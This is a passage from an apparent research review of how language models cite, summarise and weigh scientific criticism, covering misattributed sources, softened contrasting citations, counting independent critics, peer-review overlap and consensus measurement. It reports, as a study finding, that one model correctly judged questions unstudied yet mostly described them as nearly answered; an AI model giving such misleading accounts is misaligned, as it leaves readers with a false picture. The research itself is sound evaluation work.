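Overall, GLM-5.1 rated the source as failing to support the statement in 15.9% of cases, and Claude did so in 10.6%. The true rates may be lower, because the full paper sometimes supports a claim that its abstract leaves out. Still, the agents often cited a real paper that supported only part of what they wrote. The Decoder reports that in Oppo's earlier study, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the most accurate citations of any agent, with about 66% correct.

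The newest models also exaggerate what real papers contain. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Fable, whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers that the systems could not find by searching, so the right answer was probably nearly always no. The answers included 43 claims that a cited paper addressed the whole question or all but one core part of it. Thirty-four of these claims failed an independent check because the cited paper differed from the question in several core parts or was even less relevant.

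When the models checked the cited papers in a separate step, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger test with constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. A similar check could probably catch many misattributed critiques if the model opened each comment it had cited and looked for the objection. But Zyskind did not test criticism, and the check needs access to the source.

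Hirsch and colleagues told the writing component not to use information without a citation, and gave it passages copied from the sources instead of the agent's intermediate notes. These changes raised the share of statements fully supported by their citations by 5%.

Misattribution can also come from citing criticism second-hand. Ong, Merle and colleagues tested four research tools in early 2025 on their own specialty, the use of eye examinations to detect disease elsewhere in the body, in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* (2025). They closely examined articles from the best tool, which ran on OpenAI's o1 pro. It credited some non-existent articles to real researchers and, in several places, paraphrased earlier reviews instead of the original studies. An agent that took criticism from a review in this way would repeat any mistake in the review.

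### Do models soften criticism?

The main evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared citations written by humans and models at the same points in the same papers. They took 1,746 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2025 and removed one citing sentence at a time, 63,944 in all. They gave six models the paper's title, the section heading, the sentences on either side and the number of works cited, then asked each model to name that many real papers and write a replacement sentence. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the originals.

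In one case, the human authors had cited a study to argue that language models fail at theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, when they have to act on that reasoning. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a different study and a sentence saying that models can show this ability.

Gemini 3 Flash labelled the human and model sentences separately as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. Humans wrote contrasting citations 19% of the time, and the models did so 10.7% to 17.2% of the time.

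| Writer | Contrasting share of all citations | Contrasting citations that stayed contrasting |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 19% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% |

When the models replaced a contrasting sentence written by a human, their version was also contrasting in only 34.6% to 50.6% of cases. Neutral mentions stayed neutral in 60% to 80% of cases. The models replaced a contrasting sentence with a supporting one 12.5% to 31.1% of the time, but replaced a supporting sentence with a contrasting one only 3.6% to 7.6% of the time.

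Liu and colleagues put it too strongly when they conclude that models turn criticism into endorsement far more often than the reverse. The models never saw the criticism and had to guess from the context that the author wanted to dispute something. They also wrote many supporting sentences regardless of what the human had written. GPT-5.1 did so in 41% of all gaps but only 29% of those where a human had written a contrasting sentence, so it picked up some of the disagreement from the surrounding text. The same was true of Claude 3.5 Haiku (38% and 31%) and Qwen2.5-72B (39% and 28%).

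The size of the effect is uncertain too. To check Gemini's labels, three annotators classified 90 of the human-written sentences. Gemini matched their majority vote 73% of the time (a kappa of 0.60), but the annotators gave a different label to a third of the sentences it called contrasting. For 77 of the gaps, they also classified GPT-5.1's replacement. By their majority vote, 26% of the human sentences and 18% of the replacements were contrasting, a difference of about six sentences. By Gemini's labels, the shares were 35% and 19%, a difference twice as large. Models therefore seem to write fewer contrasting citations than humans, but the difference may be smaller than the main results suggest.

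Live web search made little difference. In a sample of 599 gaps, a third of which originally held contrasting sentences, GPT-5.1 wrote contrasting citations 10.9% of the time without search and 10.2% with it. Search can find papers to cite, but it doesn't reveal that the author meant to disagree with one.

These results apply most directly to models that help write papers. If authors accept such sentences, future articles will contain fewer visible disputes, and a model that surveys them will find less criticism to report. In their contrasting citations, the models also cited work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the work humans cited, which suggests that a closed-book answer may favour long-established critics over recent ones.

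The results provide much less evidence about how faithfully a model reports criticism it has read. A model summarising Redfield's comment can read the objection and doesn't have to guess. "Contrasting" citations also include routine comparisons with older systems, so some of the missing citations were never criticism. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models may still blur a clear conclusion. When Zyskind asked GPT-6-Astra for a yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the 40 questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In most of the others, it acknowledged that the question was open but suggested that earlier work had nearly answered it. A model might similarly recognise that a comment rejects a paper's main claim and then write that the comment "raises some questions", but nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers could do so by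 having models summarise critical comments and asking people to rate how strong the criticism is in each comment and each summary.

### How often do models invent critics?

No published study seems to measure how often models invent critiques of named papers. The closest results are for false claims of retraction, one kind of invented critique, which were rare in Thelwall's test but common in Metze's (see the previous section). However, a model can answer "no" when asked whether a paper has been retracted, while saying there are none is less natural when asked for a paper's main criticisms. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) study false statements in peer reviews, but these are mistakes about the paper under review, not about what other critics have published.

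The rates for hallucinated references cannot replace the missing measurement. A model may falsely attribute an objection to a comment that doesn't exist, but another critic may have published the same objection elsewhere. A model can also invent critics by writing "critics have argued" without naming a source, which a count of references would miss. The rates also don't carry over from one kind of request to another. Topaz and colleagues asked for a complete reference every time, whereas a model describing a paper's reception can leave out critics it can't recall reliably.

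The studies justify distrusting a critic's name that a model supplies from memory, especially a coauthor's. They also show that a working link in a research agent's report is weak evidence that the linked source contains the objection.

A direct test would need papers whose published criticism someone has already collected, such as the arsenic paper with its eight technical comments. It would also need papers with little or no known criticism, where models would have the most room to invent it. Judges would look up every objection in each answer and record whether the named source exists, whether it contains the objection, and whether anyone else has made it. Objections credited to unnamed "critics" would be the hardest to score, because judges would have no source to check.

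## Can a model tell a widely shared critique from one person's objection?

A model could describe every criticism of a paper accurately and still mislead the reader about how many critics there are. Ten critical passages may come from ten laboratories, or from one laboratory repeating the same complaint. A model has to count the people who reached an objection independently to tell whether it is widely shared.

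### A rule for counting critics

A simple rule is to group the passages that allege the same fault, merge critics who share authors, and drop those who only repeat an earlier critic. Suppose a model finds 12 critical passages about a made-up paper by Smith:

| Passages | Who wrote them | Alleged fault | Independent critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One research group | Contaminated samples | 1 |
| 4 | Authors who merely cite that group | Contaminated samples | 0 |
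| 2 | Two unrelated groups | Contaminated samples | 2 |
| 1 | Another unrelated group | Too few samples | 1 |

The result is one critique with three independent critics and another with one. A tally of passages would have given 11 and 1.

Grouping requires a definition of "the same fault". *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the part of the paper a critic targets, the criticism itself and the evidence for it. If one reader says Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, they are making different criticisms of the same target. If both say the error bars are missing, they are making the same criticism, even if they quote different sentences to support it.

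Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, similarly defines a critique as one problem that needs one fix. By that standard, the phosphate in the arsenic team's growth medium and the poorly purified DNA count as separate critiques. Both involve contamination, but a cleaner medium would not have purified the DNA.

When critiques that share an author are merged, Rosemary Redfield's blog post, technical comment and magazine article count as one critic. Merging can be too strict in fields where hundreds of people sign each paper, because it could combine nearly everyone into one critic.

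An author who cites an earlier critic should count as a separate critic only if they add a test or argument of their own, since a new test could have shown that the objection was wrong. Repeated citation alone can make an objection seem better supported than it is, as the next section explains.

Even careful counting gives only an upper limit on the number of independent critics, because people can pick up an objection from a blog or a conference without citing the source. Redfield published the DNA-purification objection online before the technical comments appeared, and we can't tell from the author lists whether anyone else learned of it there. When critics support the same criticism with different evidence, they are more likely to have reached it independently, but the difference doesn't prove that they did.

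A model should also compare the number of critics with the number of citing papers that assess the disputed claim. Three critics among 30 independent groups that examined a claim by Smith are weaker evidence of a widely shared critique than three among four, but dividing by all 400 papers that cite Smith would give less than 1% in both cases. In Branch's study of the fisheries paper, only about 73 of the 664 citing papers mentioned the disputed projection, and some of those may not have assessed it. A model should count supporters by the same rule as critics, because supporters also share authors and repeat one another.

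### How often human reviewers raise the same point

Peer review is the best available test of whether a model can count how many critics share an objection. Several experts assess the same manuscript, normally without seeing one another's first reports, so it is clear how many people could have raised each objection.

Reviewers rarely raise the same points. In a 1990 study by Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg, which Gusev cites, two reviewers of the same paper usually shared no criticisms. Kim and colleagues examined published reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Another reviewer of the same paper made the same criticism in only 25.8% of cases, and criticised the same part of the paper in 43.8%.

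Kim and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 3.4%, which is the share of all possible pairs of criticisms that match. Two reviews with nine points each form 81 pairs. If they share two points, that is 22% of each review but only 2.5% of the pairs.

A point that only one reviewer raises is usually not a mistake. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) collected the flaws that human and automated reviewers found in 600 machine-learning papers. Of the flaws that humans found, 83.6% were raised by only one reviewer each. The model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite checked each flaw against the paper and accepted 94.2% of those from one reviewer and 96.4% of those from several. The model tended to accept flaws, so both rates may be too high, but experts also judged many single-reviewer flaws to be valid and critical.

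A critique raised by only one reviewer may also have more support among experts than the reviews show. If every expert would endorse an objection but each independently had only a 25% chance of writing it down, then with three reviewers, only one would mention it in 73% of the cases where anyone did. Published comments can understate support in the same way.

A reviewer who doesn't mention an objection hasn't necessarily rejected it. Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues (2026) note in *When Reviews Disagree* that explicit contradictions between reviewers are relatively rare. They used GPT-4o mini to pick out pairs of reviews that seemed to conflict, but annotators found a contradiction in only 352 of the 800 pairs in the final dataset. Reviewers mostly talk about different things. If one of three reviewers raises an objection, a model should therefore report that one reviewer objected, and should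 say the other two disagreed only if they addressed the point.

Peer review is becoming a less reliable test because reviewers increasingly use language models. Gusev used GPT-6 Luna to extract and group the criticisms in reviews from three machine-learning conferences and several journals. At the conference ICLR, the overlap between two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% in the 2026 edition to 21.3% in the 2027 edition, whose reviews were written in 2026. Overlap is the number of problems both reviews raised, divided by the number in the review that raised fewer. A third review added an average of 6.12 new problems in the 2026 edition and 5.46 in the 2027 edition.

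In those two editions, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as machine-written or machine-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper. In the journals, the gap was 5.4 points. To test whether a uniform writing style just made the reviewers' comments easier to match, Gusev had a model rewrite older human reviews. This raised the overlap by less than one percentage point, so style explains only part of the gap.

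Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used a model without the detector catching it. Two reviews under different people's names are therefore weaker evidence of independent judgement than in 2020.

### Can a model group criticisms correctly?

Models can usually tell whether two criticisms are the same, but they may still overstate how many are shared. Kim and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's judgements with human labels for 164 pairs of criticisms. The model correctly identified 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the non-matching pairs.

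Matches between human reviewers are so rare that even this small error rate matters. Of 1,000 pairs, about 34 would truly match. GPT-5.4 would find 30 of them and wrongly match 31 others, so about half of the matches it reported would be false. The sample is too small to rule out that GPT-5.4 correctly rejects 99% of non-matching pairs, in which case about a quarter of its reported matches would be false.

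Kim and colleagues corrected their totals with a standard formula. If *a* is the share of pairs that the model matches, *r* its recall and *s* the share of non-matching pairs it rejects, the true share of matching pairs is (*a* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1). This lowers an apparent 6.05% to 3.4%. The correction works for averages over many papers, but it can't show which matches are false. For a single paper, a person or a second model needs to check each match.

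Gusev compared GPT-6 Luna's groups of criticisms with the majority vote of three other models and found a precision of 83.6% and a recall of 78.4%. These figures measure how closely the models agree, not whether a human expert would group the criticisms the same way. When each of the four models extracted and grouped the criticisms from the same reviews itself, the measured overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%.

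The matching rule matters even more than the choice of model. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found an overlap of about 35% between human reviewers at ICLR, roughly three times Gusev's figure for 2026. Most of the gap probably comes from different rules for what counts as the same point, though the studies also cover different years. A model that reports "several critics raised this" should therefore quote the passages it combined.

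### Do models find the points that several reviewers raised?

Liang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 was more likely to raise points that several reviewers had raised. They gave it the text of 3,096 papers from *Nature*-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions, and asked it for feedback. A program then matched GPT-4's comments with those of the human reviewers.

| Reviewers who raised a point | GPT-4 also raised it, *Nature* family | GPT-4 also raised it, ICLR |
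|---|---|---|
| One | 11.4% | 15.4% |
| Two | 20.7% | 26.2% |
| Three or more | 31.7% | 39.3% |

GPT-4 was nearly three times as likely to raise a point made by at least three reviewers as a point made by only one. The most likely explanation is that some flaws are easier for both people and models to notice.

This doesn't mean that GPT-4 could identify shared critiques, because most of the points it matched were probably raised by only one reviewer. If 83.6% of all points are raised by only one reviewer, as Phan and colleagues found, the ICLR rates imply that between two thirds and three quarters of the matched points were too. This estimate is rough and combines papers from different years. GPT-4 also never saw the reviews, so the test measured what it noticed in a paper rather than what it knew about the paper's critics.

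Kim and colleagues gave the same task to three models newer than GPT-4 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). The models ran as agents that could search the web and open supplementary files and code, but could not open the published paper or its reviews. A single model raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same share as another human did. Together, the three models criticised the same part of the paper in 83.0% of cases but made the same criticism in only 46.3%.

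The models did better on the criticisms that experts rated correct, significant and well supported. One model raised 36.3% of these and the three together raised 59.2%. This suggests that models tend to notice important flaws, but an important flaw isn't necessarily one that several people reported. No later study seems to have repeated Liang's comparison by number of reviewers.

A model also omits fewer criticisms when it can write a longer list. On the benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from these papers, GPT-5.4 raised 26.6% of the experts' validated criticisms when it could list five points, and 42.3% when it could list fifteen. If a short answer leaves out an objection, that is therefore little evidence that the objection is unimportant.

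Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *CLAIMCHECK*, found much less overlap using older models and a narrower task. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1 a claim that a reviewer had disputed and asked each model for a weakness in it. GPT-4o then judged more than 80% of the answers to be different from the reviewer's objection. A different objection can still be valid, but many of the answers were generic, and some wrongly denied that the paper discussed the claim.

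Models also emphasise different kinds of flaws than human reviewers do. Liang and colleagues found that human reviewers were about eleven times more likely than GPT-4 to comment on novelty. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which includes GPT-5.1, reports that this difference persists in newer models. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that three models often complained about weak comparisons with earlier methods, whereas human reviewers more often complained about missing analysis of computing costs. A model that guesses a paper's main criticisms from its text alone could therefore underweight a complaint about novelty, even if every reviewer had made it.

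### Criticisms with no basis in the paper

Models sometimes make incorrect criticisms of a paper. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from humans and models. The scientists rated 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, 83.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 81.9% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. The best human reviewer of each paper scored 92.3% on average and the worst 79.1%. Criticisms whose main point was unclear were also rated incorrect, so not every incorrect rating was for a factual error.

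A common mistake was reporting that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air quality in China had not corrected a known bias in its pollution data, but the paper described the correction over several lines, with an equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the agents summarising what they have read when their context window fills up, which can lose details.

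Other objections were accurate but didn't account for a field's norms. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A physicist agreed that the detail was missing but called the comment irrelevant, because collaborations at CERN keep such material internal. The objection sounds like one many physicists would share, but specialists in that area may not consider the missing detail a flaw.

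Automated reviewers vary in how often they make invalid criticisms. In Phan and colleagues' test, the rate was about 3.6% for Reviewer2 and 16.2% for CycleReviewer. Both figures are probably too low, because the model that checked the criticisms rarely rejected any.

Existing fact-checking programs do little to filter out such errors. Lin and colleagues inserted false statements into real conference reviews and tested whether verification tools could find them. Four specialised verifiers did little better than chance at telling which reviews contained false statements. On single sentences, the best prompting method, which gave a general-purpose model worked examples and passages retrieved from the paper, was 82% accurate. Training a model on this kind of data improved detection considerably, so a dedicated checker may be feasible.

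Experts don't always agree on which criticisms are unfounded. Ou and colleagues measured how closely five researchers agreed when rating how well founded reviewers' objections were, and found agreement below 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is usually easier to establish whether someone published an objection than whether the objection is well founded.

### Why agreement among models is not agreement among experts

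An objection that several models all make to a paper isn't necessarily widely accepted, because the models are not a sample of the experts and their answers aren't independent of one another.

Suppose each of three models has a 15% chance of misreading a passage. If their errors were independent, all three would misread it about 0.3% of the time. If the same awkward wording confused them all, that could rise to 15%, and their agreement would then be no more reliable than a single model's reading.

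In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, models missed many of the same errors, but not all. The best of the eleven systems caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. If their misses had been independent, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all eleven, rather than seven in 100. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, which makes shared misses more likely. Running the same model three times didn't uncover additional errors.

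Pooling is still a good way to find flaws, since it found 22 errors that the best system missed. So an objection from only one model may well be correct. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments, including duplicates, but Litvak did not measure false positives, so it is unknown how many of those comments were wrong.

Models also agree with one another far more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues found that criticisms from two models matched in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and a model. Each model could list only five points, which may have pushed the models towards the same major flaws, but the overlap between models and humans was low under the same limit.

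*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls this the "hivemind effect" and also finds that AI reviewers have a narrower range of views than human reviewers. Better design reduces the problem somewhat. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), repeated reviews from a system of cooperating agents scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.01 to 0.02 for models trained specifically to write reviews.

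The newest models share a focus on appendices that expert reviewers don't have. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked two OpenAI models (GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) to review recent conference papers with long appendices. For ICLR 2027 papers, an average of 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on an appendix. In human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024, the share was 8.4%.

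The two groups reviewed different papers, and only 14% of the weaknesses the models identified came from the appendix alone. Even so, all four models could object to the same statistical detail on page 30 without any specialist caring about it. Human reviewers also seem to be focusing more on appendices. In human reviews for ICLR 2027, 27.6% of weaknesses involved an appendix, probably because reviewers were using these models.

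Agreement among models is some evidence of what experts think, because models learn from what experts write. In Liang's study, GPT-4 was also more likely to raise a point that several reviewers shared. Such agreement can help a reader decide which objections to look for first, but only published sources can show who has made them.

### A direct test

Like the test for invented critics in the previous section, a direct test would use papers with known critics, such as the arsenic and fisheries papers. Journals that publish their peer reviews could supply many more such papers. Reviews from before ChatGPT would be best, because the reviewers could not have taken their points from the model being tested.

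For each paper, two people would apply the counting rule separately, then resolve any disagreements. They would mix the shared and isolated critiques with invented ones and rewrite them all in the same style and length, so that a model couldn't use the wording to tell them apart. The model would judge whether each critique had been published, estimate how many independent critics had made it, and rank the critiques by how widely they were shared.

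The invented critiques have to be plausible, and some should be sound. Models can write sound ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, about 26% of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and experts rated 81.8% of those as correct. The test's designers would have to search for each one in case someone has already published it elsewhere. Other invented critiques should misstate the paper, like the sentences Lin and colleagues planted. A model that accepts the sound invented critiques but rejects the unsound ones is probably judging merit instead of recalling or finding a source.

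The made-up results below show why the scores for each kind of critique should stay separate:

| | Accepts shared | Accepts isolated | Accepts invented | Ranks a shared critique above an isolated one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| Model C | 90% | 70% | 10% | 90% |

Model A finds nearly every real critique, but only because it accepts almost anything as real. Model B can distinguish published objections from invented ones, but it ranks them by how widely they are shared no better than chance. Only Model C could be used to identify which criticisms matter to many experts.

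Each model should take the test once from memory, once with a search tool, and once with all the relevant documents supplied. In the last version, wrong answers would point to mistakes in reading, grouping or counting. That version should include the usual difficult cases, such as a critic who publishes twice and an author who only repeats someone else's objection.

No published benchmark seems to test whether a model can tell a widely shared critique from one person's objection, though one could easily go unnoticed among the many recent tests of AI reviewers. In the closest, *PRISM*, Phan and colleagues recorded how many reviewers raised each flaw, but they scored automated reviewers on finding flaws, not on judging how widely reviewers shared them. Researchers could use these data for part of the missing test by giving a model each paper's reviews and asking it how many reviewers raised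 each flaw.

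## How is scientific consensus measured, and can a model measure it?

Counting independent critics shows how widely an objection is shared. But a consensus also depends on the experts who never objected, and many of them have published nothing on the point. Researchers have three main ways to estimate what the whole group thinks.

| Method | What researchers count | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
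| Survey | Experts' answers to a question | Those who reply think much like those who don't |
| Paper rating | Papers that support or reject a claim | Papers that take a position represent the field |
| Citation network | Citations within and between groups of papers | Opposing camps rarely cite each other |

### Surveys

A survey is the most direct way to measure consensus, because each expert counts once, however many papers they have written, and the researchers can choose the exact wording of the claim. In June 2023, Vickers and colleagues invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions to say how strongly they agreed that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and 6,807 (34%) replied.

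Even a good response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If 97% of the people who reply to such a survey agree with a claim, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 33% to 99%. The low end is very unlikely unless people's opinions affected whether they replied, which is a bigger concern for politically charged claims than for technical ones. Researchers must also decide who counts as a relevant expert, since a general pool of scientists includes many who have never worked on the question.

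Experts can agree without each having examined the evidence. Skeptic's *Who Should You Trust?* gives the example of dentists who recommend sugar-free gum after hearing the same lectures in dental school. Their consensus is weaker evidence about gum than the same number of independent judgements would be.

A model can't poll experts, but it can look for an existing survey and report its wording, its date and who replied. Nobody has surveyed experts on most of the claims in individual papers.

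### Rating what papers state

The best-known study of this kind is about climate change. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, examined 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011. They classified 32.6% as endorsing the position that humans are causing global warming, 0.7% as rejecting it and 0.3% as uncertain about the cause. The remaining 66.4% took no position. The level of agreement depends almost entirely on what one does with that last group:

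| Abstracts counted | Share that endorse |
|---|---|
| All 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Those that endorse, reject or express uncertainty | 97.1% |
| Those that endorse or reject | about 98% |

Leaving out abstracts that state no position on the cause of warming is reasonable if the omission only reflects their topic. A study of how warming affects oysters doesn't need to discuss what causes it. But the result would be misleading if scientists who doubted the human role tended to leave their doubts out of their abstracts.

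Critics also objected that the 97.1% includes endorsements of very different strength. According to a critique republished by Ikon London Magazine, the study's introduction defines the consensus as the view that human activity is very likely causing most of the current warming. The study's data file put only 64 abstracts, or 0.5%, in the category that states this, and the critics accepted 41 of those.

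Cook and colleagues could partly answer both objections because they had also invited the papers' authors to rate their own work. Their poster on the study reports that 62% of the self-rated papers endorsed human-caused warming and 2% rejected it. Many papers whose abstracts seemed neutral therefore took a position in the full text, nearly always endorsement. However, the authors who took part may not have been typical, and the 62% still combines strong and weak endorsements.

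The critics' 0.5% is a poor measure of agreement because it counts every abstract that doesn't explicitly attribute most of the warming to humans as disagreement. It would be fairer to compare the 64 abstracts that do with those that explicitly deny it. However, the critics have a point about wording. The study supports "nearly all abstracts that take a position say humans are causing global warming", but not "97% of scientists say humans cause most of it". A model that cites the 97% should say that it is a percentage of abstracts that take a position.

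Language models make paper rating much cheaper, but they don't remove these choices.

### Looking for camps in a citation network

The network method doesn't require anyone to read the papers. Its basic measure is *modularity*, which shows how far a network divides into groups whose members mostly link to one another. Traag, in *Algorithms and Dynamical Models for Communities and Reputation in Social Networks*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

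*Q* = Σ [ *L* / *m* − (*K* / 2*m*)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. Here *m* is the total number of citations, *L* is the number inside a group, and *K* is the number of citation ends attached to the group's papers, so a citation inside the group adds two to *K*. The first term is the share of citations that fall inside the group, and the second is the share expected by chance.

Suppose a small field has 20 citations among its papers, which form two groups:

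| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Citations inside group A | 9 | 6 |
| Citations inside group B | 9 | 6 |
| Citations between the groups | 2 | 8 |
| Modularity | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Each group has half of the citation ends, so a quarter of all citations would fall inside each group by chance. In the early years, *Q* is therefore 2 × (9/20 − 0.25) = 0.40. By the later years, the groups cite each other almost as often as expected by chance, and the division has nearly disappeared.

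Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, proposed that a lasting fall in modularity shows that a consensus is forming. Modularity also depends on network size, so they divided it by the logarithm of the number of papers. A network of 10,000 papers therefore needs twice the modularity of a network of 100 papers to get the same score.

They tested the measure on claims that scientists now treat as settled, such as that smoking causes cancer and coffee doesn't, and on two questions they considered contested at the time: whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines are linked to autism. They later described three patterns. In climate research, answers quickly led to new questions (a "spiral"). Research on smoking in the 1950s kept returning to old questions (a "cycle"). The literature on vaccines and autism stayed "flat" while scientists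 responded to irrelevant criticism from outside. An unresolved network therefore doesn't always indicate a scientific dispute.

The method can show that a field has reached consensus, but not what it agrees on. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) applied it to research on children raised by same-sex couples. At the US Supreme Court, Justice Scalia had mentioned "considerable disagreement" among sociologists on this subject. In a network of 19,430 publications, scaled modularity fell sharply from the mid-1980s and stayed low from the mid-1990s. To learn what the consensus was, adams and Light had to read the most cited papers from several periods. The recent ones mostly reported no differences between these children and others.

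Their keyword search had also returned irrelevant work, such as studies of same-sex twins, so they repeated the analysis on three smaller networks built outwards from the sources cited in legal briefs and a medical statement. Modularity fell in all three, but later in the networks closest to those sources. The measured date of a consensus can therefore depend on the search.

### Does a gap between groups mean disagreement?

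Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, argued that the groups are usually specialities rather than rival camps. When they extracted the most distinctive words from abstracts on smoking and cancer, the groups corresponded to topics such as lung cancer, breast cancer and particular genes. People who study breast cancer may cite few papers on lung cancer without disagreeing with any of them.

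They also tested whether ignoring critical citations matters. They turned a random 5% or 10% of the citations into negative links and searched for groups again, repeating this 100 times for each year. The groups changed more than they did between ordinary runs of the program. Both percentages are higher than the share of critical citations in the large counts, which is below 3%. But real disputes probably cluster between particular groups, and Traag argues that clustered disputes would change the result more than random ones.

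Their most striking example comes from a Dutch newspaper debate about immigration, in which they had each reference to another participant coded as positive, neutral or negative. With the negative references marked, the program found two large camps that cited each other often, mostly to disagree. In a citation network without that coding, opponents who argue might look like a single community, though a division would still show if they ignored each other.

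Shwed and Bearman (2012) replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* that the critics had misunderstood the role of the groups in their method. The 2010 study tracks how much divisions matter to the network as a whole, so not every group has to be a camp. They also objected that labelling citations requires expert judgement, which their method was designed to avoid because it could bias the result.

Traag described reading thousands of papers to find the critical citations as unfeasible, but a language model can now do a first pass quickly, though with false alarms. The concern about bias remains, since a model's labels are judgements too. Specialisation is also still a problem for the method, because modularity can change for reasons unrelated to disagreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals, reports that modularity generally rose over two decades but fell sharply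 after the journals began to label articles by discipline. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* explains that programs that search for the grouping with the highest modularity can find groups even in random networks.

Lamers and colleagues describe two other measures of consensus. One is based on how papers share references, and it suggested more consensus in physics than in psychology. The other is based on how varied a field's language is. Neither identifies which claims researchers accept.

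### How citations can exaggerate agreement

In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg published *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, which traced one belief through 242 papers and 675 citations. The belief, which many papers stated as fact, was that beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, is produced in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease.

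Greenberg found that the evidence was much more mixed. Four papers with original data, all from the same laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or refuted it. But the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this evidence. Reviews and other papers without relevant data then repeated the belief, and some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact.

A model that rated all 242 papers would probably have reported a strong consensus. It might have been right that most people in the field accepted the belief, but the number of papers would have greatly exaggerated the evidence. Counting supporters by the previous section's rule would reveal this, because the four supportive papers came from one laboratory. The model would also have to look for the six papers that hardly anyone cited.

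### A model reads the literature on superconductivity

High-temperature superconductors carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that the conventional theory can't explain, and physicists still disagree about the mechanism. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to map the dispute. They collected 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited 10% from each year, a total of 17,937. A program grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the topics into nine possible mechanisms.

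OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then read each abstract and scored its support for each mechanism from 0 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fully supportive"), guided by 25 expert-labelled examples. It gave at least one non-zero score to 5,446 papers, which supported an average of 1.79 mechanisms each. The scores show a plausible history of the field. Early papers mostly favoured an explanation based on vibrations in the crystal. After the discovery of copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s, support spread across several rival mechanisms.

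Cheng and colleagues tested how stable the scores were on 50 random papers by varying the wording of the examples and abstracts, the randomness of the output, and the model. The overall distribution and ranking of the mechanisms changed little. The largest differences came from switching between five OpenAI models.

Stable scores don't establish Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the system extracts "reliable scientific knowledge". A model that mistakes every mention of a mechanism for support will make the same mistake each time, and related models may make it too. The sample was also small. Cheng and colleagues drew the 50 papers without requiring a non-zero score, and only 30% of the full set had a non-zero score, so perhaps 15 of the 50 addressed a mechanism at all. Agreement that the other 35 are irrelevant makes the scores look stable without testing the difficult judgements.

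The coherence of the results is somewhat better evidence, because gpt-5-mini linked mechanisms to the experiments that physicists normally use to study them, which random errors would not produce. But the model had presumably learned these associations in training, so it could have inferred a likely mechanism from the name of the material instead of from the paper's argument. Cheng and colleagues had no answer key to check this against, but physicists could create one by scoring a few hundred new abstracts without seeing the model's answers.

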